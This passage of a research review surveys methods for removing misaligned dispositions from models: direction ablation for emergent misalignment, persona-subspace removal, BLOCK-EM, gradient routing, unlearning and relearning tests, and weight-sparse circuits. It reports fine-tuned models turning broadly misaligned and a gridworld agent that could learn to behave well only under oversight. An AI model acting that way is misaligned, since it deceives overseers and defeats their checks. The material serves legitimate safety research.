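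In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.28%.

The increase is surprising because removing information might be expected to have no effect here. It may occur because directional ablation sets the amount along a direction to zero, which need not be a neutral value. For example, if the medical model normally has −2 along the code direction and this negative amount suppresses harmful answers, setting it to zero would remove that suppression. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same problem with zero ablation of a neuron. Comparing the result with the effects of ablating several random directions, and of setting the amount to its average, would help test this explanation.

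Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found that ablating a direction from insecure code did not reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, although in their case it did not increase it either. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the model's own direction in the most effective group of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left them near 22%. Ablating the model's own direction at all layers reduced them to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

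Drake and Eberstadt suspected that high cosines between directions partly reflect the shape of the activation space. Suppose two directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but if every activation tends to be large in the first coordinate, that similarity is weak evidence about misalignment. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. A correction of this kind, called whitening, reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest of the six whitened cosines, between code and medical advice, was 0.27. Repeating the training on the same code data with new random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low values. They conclude that the misbehaviour occupies several partly shared directions.

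Whitening weakens the case for one common direction, but it does not account for the ablations in which a direction borrowed from another model removed 78% and 90% of the misbehaviour. The results are easier to reconcile if the direction depends on the training data. The borrowed directions that failed came from models trained on insecure code and were ablated in models trained on medical advice. Datasets written as advice or ordinary conversation seem to produce similar directions, and code produces different ones.

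Experiments with features support the same conclusion. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found features that make a model misbehave when added to its activations, then pushed misaligned models away from those features. In Gemma 2, pushing the model away from one feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1% across several kinds of training data. But pushing Qwen and Gemma 2 away from the features that were best at causing misbehaviour failed to suppress it across domains. This would be expected if any of several directions is enough to cause misbehaviour, as in the either-suffices network. Strengthening safety-related features that fine-tuning had weakened also worked, and reduced one Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from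 22.92% to 1.67%. This method counteracts the misbehaviour without removing its source, so the lower rate does not show that the signal for misbehaviour was gone.

### Removing the signal while the model learns

If fine-tuning strengthens a signal that the original model already contains, blocking the signal during fine-tuning might prevent the misbehaviour. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the original model read the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the response didn't change, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Before training any misaligned model, he kept four directions that captured most of this difference, and he calls the space they span a persona subspace.

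He then compared several ways of removing it:

| Where and when the subspace was removed | Misaligned answers without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| From the activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| A random subspace from the activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| From the weight gradient, throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Removing the subspace from the gradient prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing in those four directions. This made no difference, although the same subspace mattered greatly in the activations.

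A possible reason is that blocking the gradient along v freezes the weights that determine how much a matrix writes along v, but not the input it receives. Let r be those weights and x the input, so that the matrix writes r·x along v. With r = (0, 1) and x = (1, 0), it writes 0. If training changes an earlier layer so that x becomes (1, 2), it writes 2, although r has not changed. Removing v from the activations removes this output regardless of what caused it. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the adapter that wrote almost nothing along the misalignment direction and still caused the misbehaviour. Nadaf also suggests that the weight changes act on the subspace indirectly. The comparison is not exact, because he trained seven types of matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the gradient experiment.

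The complete success in the activations may have a less encouraging explanation. The model also no longer gave the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught it nothing harmful that could spread. Nadaf acknowledges that he cannot tell whether the method removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

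Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misbehaviour (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace had no such effect. The other 64% may depend on other directions, or the intervention may have been too weak because the subspace came from the original model rather than the misaligned one. Editing the weights after training worked no better. After one such edit, injecting the signal restored the misaligned preference to the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the recomputed directions lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

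Training can also find a way around a restriction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected features at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and suppress misbehaviour. During fine-tuning they added a penalty,

Σ max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original model. This is the form for features that rise with misbehaviour; for those that fall, the penalty applies to decreases. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning moves a feature in the harmful direction, so other changes remain free. At a high setting it reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six training domains, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour, which makes this a cleaner separation than Nadaf's.

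However, the misbehaviour came back with prolonged fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers to produce it. A feature that played no part at first can therefore become a substitute when training continues to reward the behaviour, even if ablating the finished model would have shown no backup.

Subtracting a direction during training can make misbehaviour worse. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed amount of the misalignment direction from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, whereas with random directions subtracted instead it was 15.5% to 19.4%. They think training compensated by strengthening the signal along the misalignment direction. Removing the direction entirely would prevent this, because anything the model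 wrote along it would be removed too.

### Is the disposition a selection criterion?

Emergent misalignment has some features of a selection criterion. Nadaf, and separately Haseeb and Tahir, give a model a question with one harmful and one acceptable answer, and measure how much more probability the model assigns to the harmful one. Fine-tuning on one topic shifts this margin between candidates on many other topics. In several experiments, ablating a direction made harmful answers rarer without making the text less coherent, which is roughly what should happen if ablation removes a selection criterion and leaves general skill intact.

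After ablation, the models mostly return to acceptable answers rather than becoming indifferent between harmful and acceptable ones, which suggests a different account. Fine-tuning may have added a preference on top of the original model's, and ablation removes the added one, so the original preference determines the answers again. Or the direction may represent a persona, the kind of speaker whose answers the model produces. The persona would then be a candidate, and the criterion would be whatever selects it over the usual assistant. Ablating the direction would remove that one candidate, much as suppressing "rabbit" removed one rhyme, and the criterion could survive.

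Li, Dai and colleagues object to the persona account too. They measured how far each question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A general preference for harm should not fade in this way. In original models instructed to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

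The instructed models varied widely around that average, with correlations ranging from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, where the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning. Some models may therefore still have a persona. The effect of distance is better evidence that the disposition is uneven. The disposition could still be a criterion that operates mainly in situations resembling its training data, much as the maze agent's preference for cheese depended on where the cheese was.

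These evaluations also score single answers to questions. An agent with a harmful goal would adapt its actions to its circumstances to serve that goal, and giving bad advice in a fifth of answers does not establish that a model does this. A more direct test would give the misaligned model tasks in which the same harmful outcome requires different steps each time, including some that look harmless on their own. The case for a selection criterion would be much stronger if the model consistently pursued that outcome, and if ablating the direction ended the pursuit but left the model able to take the same steps on request.

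## Training a network to keep a mechanism in one place

Every ablation described so far began with a search through a finished network, and any copy of the mechanism that the search misses can keep the behaviour going. The alternative is to choose a region before training, make the mechanism form there, and then ablate that region. Nadaf's method and BLOCK-EM tried to stop an unwanted behaviour from forming, whereas *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets it form but controls where in the network this happens.

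### Gradient routing, step by step

1. Label some of the training data that teaches the unwanted behaviour.
2. Choose a region of the network to hold it, such as a few dozen extra neurons in several layers.
3. Train the network. On labelled data, the whole network runs as usual, but a mask stops the resulting gradients from changing anything outside the region. Other data can update every part.
4. After training, ablate the region.

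The mask acts only on the backward pass, in which training works out how each part of the network affected the error. Let L be the error, v the output of one part, and u any later part that reads from v. Ordinary training computes the slope of L with respect to v by adding up the effects through every u. Gradient routing gives each connection a weight α:

∂L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) × ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and with α = 0 no gradient flows back along the connection. A negative α reverses the update, which makes the affected part of the network perform worse on the labelled data. Researchers can set α separately for each example, or even for each word.

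### Absorption

Labels are rarely complete, and training on unlabelled examples of the same behaviour could build a second copy of the mechanism outside the region. Cloud and colleagues argue that this happens less than one would expect, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled data creates features in the region that are also active on similar unlabelled data. These features reduce the error on that data, which leaves little for the rest of the network to learn from.

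A small calculation shows how this would limit duplication. Let r be what the region adds to the margin between options A and B, let s be what the rest of the network adds, and let the training error be (2 − r − s)². The slope is the same for r and s, so unlabelled data raises both equally. Without labels, each ends at 1. Ablating the region then leaves only s, and the usual bias of −0.5 brings the margin to 0.5, so the network still picks A. If labelled data first raises r to 1.8, unlabelled data raises r and s by only 0.1 each, and s ends at 0.1. Ablating the region then leaves a margin of −0.4, so the network picks B. Dropout, one suggested cause of backup heads, would counteract this because the error would return whenever dropout switched the region off.

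In an experiment that fits this idea, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter language model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which they had routed.

Absorption does not always happen. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. In one version, this decoder's average error on the digits 0–4 was 0.33 when training also penalised large and correlated encodings, but 0.09 without those penalties, nearly as low as its error on 5–9. Routing had controlled which digits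 trained each half, but the features learned for 5–9 could also describe 0–4. Leaving the digits 0–4 out of training altogether gave much the same result. Other regions can therefore support a behaviour even when it was trained in only one.

### Removing a topic from a language model

In a fuller test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. These forest stories made up 20% of the data. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed words to them according to how typical each word was of the forest stories. In the original neurons of those layers, "tree" had a weight of −0.75 and "the" had a weight of 1. "Bird", which was about four times as common in forest stories as in others, had a weight between the two. After training, they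 deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

The paper compares this method with three others. Data filtering leaves the labelled stories out and trains from scratch. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted text. DEMix gives forest stories their own MLPs and deletes those afterwards.

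When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than any other method, including filtering, and the loss was still the highest after retraining on 64 forest stories. DEMix failed unless every story had a label. Its special MLPs run only on labelled stories, so they cannot reduce the error on unlabelled ones, and the other MLPs learn about forests instead. DEMix's failure is good evidence for the proposed explanation of absorption, in which the region must be active on unlabelled data.

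With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues had corrected for the general damage that routing caused. That damage grew with the amount of routed data. One ablated model had evidently lost the word "tree" but still wrote sentences that needed it, such as "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

They also tried the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.939 on ordinary web text and by 1.687 on text relevant to biological weapons. The loss was higher on the biological texts, relative to its original level, only after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and then retrained it on two of the biological texts. It was then 0.182 above its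 original level on the biological texts and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. An increase of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next word about 17% less probability than before, so much of its knowledge had either remained or returned quickly. The increase was still 0.171 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, which shows that the method had affected more than those words.

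### Removing one of two goals by design

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to pursue two goals and then removed one. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost in random places. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted an agent that goes to the diamond, not the ghost.

The training process only sometimes records which of the two squares the agent reached. Each square is under oversight with probability p. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the process records only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only under oversight. At p = 10%, neither square is under oversight in 81% of the grids.

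The agent's network has two parts called experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a gate that decides how to mix them:

output = Γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) × (ghost expert),

where the gate sets Γ between 0 and 1 for each state of the grid. Training rewards the agent equally for reaching either square. When it reaches a diamond under oversight, the update changes only the diamond expert and teaches the gate to favour that expert. A ghost under oversight does the same for the ghost expert. All other episodes produce an ordinary update. After training, the researchers fix Γ at 1, which ablates the ghost expert.

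In an ordinary update, each expert's gradient is proportional to its share of the mixture, and Γ is the diamond expert's share. If the gate has learned from a few labelled episodes to set Γ to 0.1 when the agent is heading for a ghost, the ghost expert receives 90% of the gradient from an unlabelled episode of the same kind. Little ghost-seeking then builds up in the diamond expert. This account of absorption is an inference from the formula.

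The comparison methods used a single expert and no gate.

| Method | Training signal | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, then ablation | Reward for either square in every episode; labels decide which expert learns | Goes to the diamond, and passes through the ghost if it is on the way |
| Naive training | Penalty for a ghost under oversight, reward for any other end square | Avoids ghosts under oversight and goes to nearer ghosts without it |
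| Data filtering | Only episodes with a known outcome | Fails to find the best route to the diamond when oversight is below 40% |
| Oracle filtering | A random sample of episodes, all with a known outcome | Goes to the diamond, but learns more slowly |

Cloud and colleagues tested the agents on 512 random grids, scoring 1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, with a small discount for each step. At 5% oversight, the ablated agent did about as well as naive training and data filtering did with six times as much oversight. It still achieved a useful score at 1%. Oracle filtering can see every outcome, which the task does not allow, yet at 10% oversight it needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing. With enough training, oracle filtering scored about 0.2 points higher.

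The final score is lower because the ablated agent still runs into ghosts. It virtually never seeks one out, but if a ghost lies on the shortest path to the diamond, the agent walks into it and the episode ends. Ablation removed the attraction to ghosts, but the diamond expert had never learned to avoid them. This is a success if the aim is to end the pursuit of a goal, but it is not enough if the outcome itself must be prevented.

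Both the gate and the routing were necessary. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate at an equal mixture throughout training, the experts specialised early but then lost most of their specialisation. With the gate but without routing, the experts did not specialise reliably.

This is the closest existing test of removing a goal by design. The ablation removed one goal in every position and left the agent's skill intact, a result that the ablations of the cheese-seeking mouse only approached. The agent kept its skill partly because each expert is a complete network that can find a path on its own. The ablation deleted the ghost expert's path-finding along with its goal, but the diamond expert had a second copy of the skill. In effect, the design duplicates the skill so that the goals can be separate. This duplication takes few extra resources in a 5-by-5 grid but might take many in a large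 model.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as computing the shortest path to a tile, from a disposition, which determines which available path the agent takes. A disposition is very close to a selection criterion. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to localise than capabilities, since harmful and harmless behaviour often require the same skills. But the rest of the network has never run without the disposition, so it may behave incoherently after the disposition is ablated, and further training to fix this could bring the disposition back. The gridworld agent avoided this problem because its diamond expert could act alone.

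### Later work with imperfect labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how much unlabelled data leaks out of the region. Their version, selective gradient masking, masks the gradients of the weights rather than those of the activations. Labelled examples of the unwanted topic still run through the whole network, and gradients still flow back through every layer, but only the region's weights change. The researchers also switch the region off for some of the wanted training data, so that the rest of the network learns to handle that kind of data without it. This should reduce the general damage from the later ablation.

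Their first model had 64 million parameters and was trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. At every error rate above zero, the ablated model was worse at Spanish than a model trained on filtered data, but it was also slightly worse at English.

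Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to become as good at it as the ablated model, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the ablated model read. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the network read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, and after ablation it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. That is a leakage of 0.7%, whereas a filtered model always has a leakage of 100% by this definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

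Shilov and colleagues also tested absorption directly by presenting Spanish text, without masking, to a network trained with perfect labels and measuring which weights it would change. The region's weights would change most relative to their size. This shows that a network in which Spanish is already localised tends to keep new Spanish in the region. It is weaker evidence about early training, when the region has not yet learned anything. Spanish would also change the other weights almost as much as English would, which the researchers cannot fully reconcile with the low leakage.

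Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. These labels are imperfect, because an article on medicine or chemistry can teach biology too. At the same level of general knowledge, the ablated model was worse at biology than models trained without biology articles, even when medicine, chemistry and environment articles were also left out. The method's drawback was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the computing power spent on training. The model is smaller than the 0.7-billion-parameter one in the virology experiment, and Shilov and colleagues regard their results as a proof of concept.

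### Relearning as a test of removal

If an ablation leaves part of a mechanism behind, further training should restore the behaviour quickly. Lo, Cohen and Barez tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), using small language models they had fine-tuned to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names, set the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

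| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly everything and regained it after two passes through the training data. The neurons that took over tended to be in earlier layers and had often responded to related things before. One neuron that originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond also to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Damascus".

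In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking did not find the neurons most important to this model. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably do not capture coherent concepts needed for the task, but that would be a reason to expect less damage. Their evidence about targeted removal is therefore weaker for this model than for DistilBERT.

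The retraining data contained place names and could have taught the skill afresh, so relearning does not prove that a copy survived. The network should be compared with one that never learned the skill. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison by fine-tuning their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the models were as good at biology as an ordinary model.

| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
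|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking, then ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The localised model took seven times as long to relearn biology as the RMU model, and as long as a model that had read hardly any biology. This is strong evidence that the ablation removed the knowledge rather than hiding it. A small part of the delay may reflect the model's slightly lower general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its later relearning followed the same course as that of the model trained without biology articles. Nobody has run this test on the gridworld agent, though it would be easy to reward the ablated agent for reaching ghosts and compare its progress with that of an agent that has only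 ever sought diamonds.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to make every mechanism in a network small enough to find. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

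The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that could still do it with every other node held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models of equal overall ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

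Gao and colleagues found that ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, so the circuit is sufficient. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance, so it is also necessary. The second test matters more for removing a behaviour, because it would reveal a duplicate elsewhere in the network. Sparse networks still have some redundancy. To simplify a circuit that counts nested brackets, the researchers had to remove a few apparently redundant components by hand and strengthen the others to compensate.

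Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, objects that the search can produce a circuit the original network does not use. Drori trained small sparse models on stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model has to follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". A sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also functioned differently in the circuit than in the full network.

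The most serious result for ablation comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can choose the final pronoun by matching the sex of the first person or by taking the opposite sex to the second, and both rules work when the two people are of opposite sex. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them followed only the second rule and failed when both people were of the same sex. The full network was right in 81% of those same-sex cases, so it must have been using the first rule. Ablating a circuit that follows only the second rule could therefore leave the network's real mechanism in place.

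Drori blames the search, not sparse training. He also replaced ablated values with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter on the essay, apparently from Gao's team, praises the evidence that nodes change function but says that averages generally gave smaller circuits in the team's own experiments, the opposite of what Drori found. Another commenter attributes the problem to ablating so many nodes at once, since a search can choose ablations whose side effects cancel. This commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the remaining nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works under every choice. Gao and colleagues say that their test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

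These objections apply mainly to sufficiency. Ablating the circuits was still found to harm performance, but that does not show that the damage is specific to the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that far more single weights have a recognisable function in sparse models than in ordinary ones, but that one weight can belong to many circuits. Ablating a weight to stop one behaviour may therefore disturb others.

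### Choosing the behaviour in advance

The main limit of gradient routing is that someone must know before training which behaviour to localise, and be able to recognise examples of it. Absorption reduces the labels required, to 1% in the gridworld, but some are still needed. Cloud and colleagues could label ghosts because they had put them in the gridworld. In the cheese mazes, most successful training episodes served both goals, so no label could have assigned them to just one. Almost by definition, the training data does not separate a goal that misgeneralises from the intended goal. Emergent misalignment would have been just as hard to route, because nobody expected training on flawed code to produce a general disposition.

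Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to which data they routed, how large a region they chose and how strongly they masked gradients, even when they knew the target. They list how to choose data for localising a broad capability as an open problem.

Weight sparsity does not require a choice before training, but researchers still need a task that brings out a behaviour to find its circuit. In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the circuitry for high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large one only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. This would take less computing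 power, but researchers would again have to know which inputs to choose.
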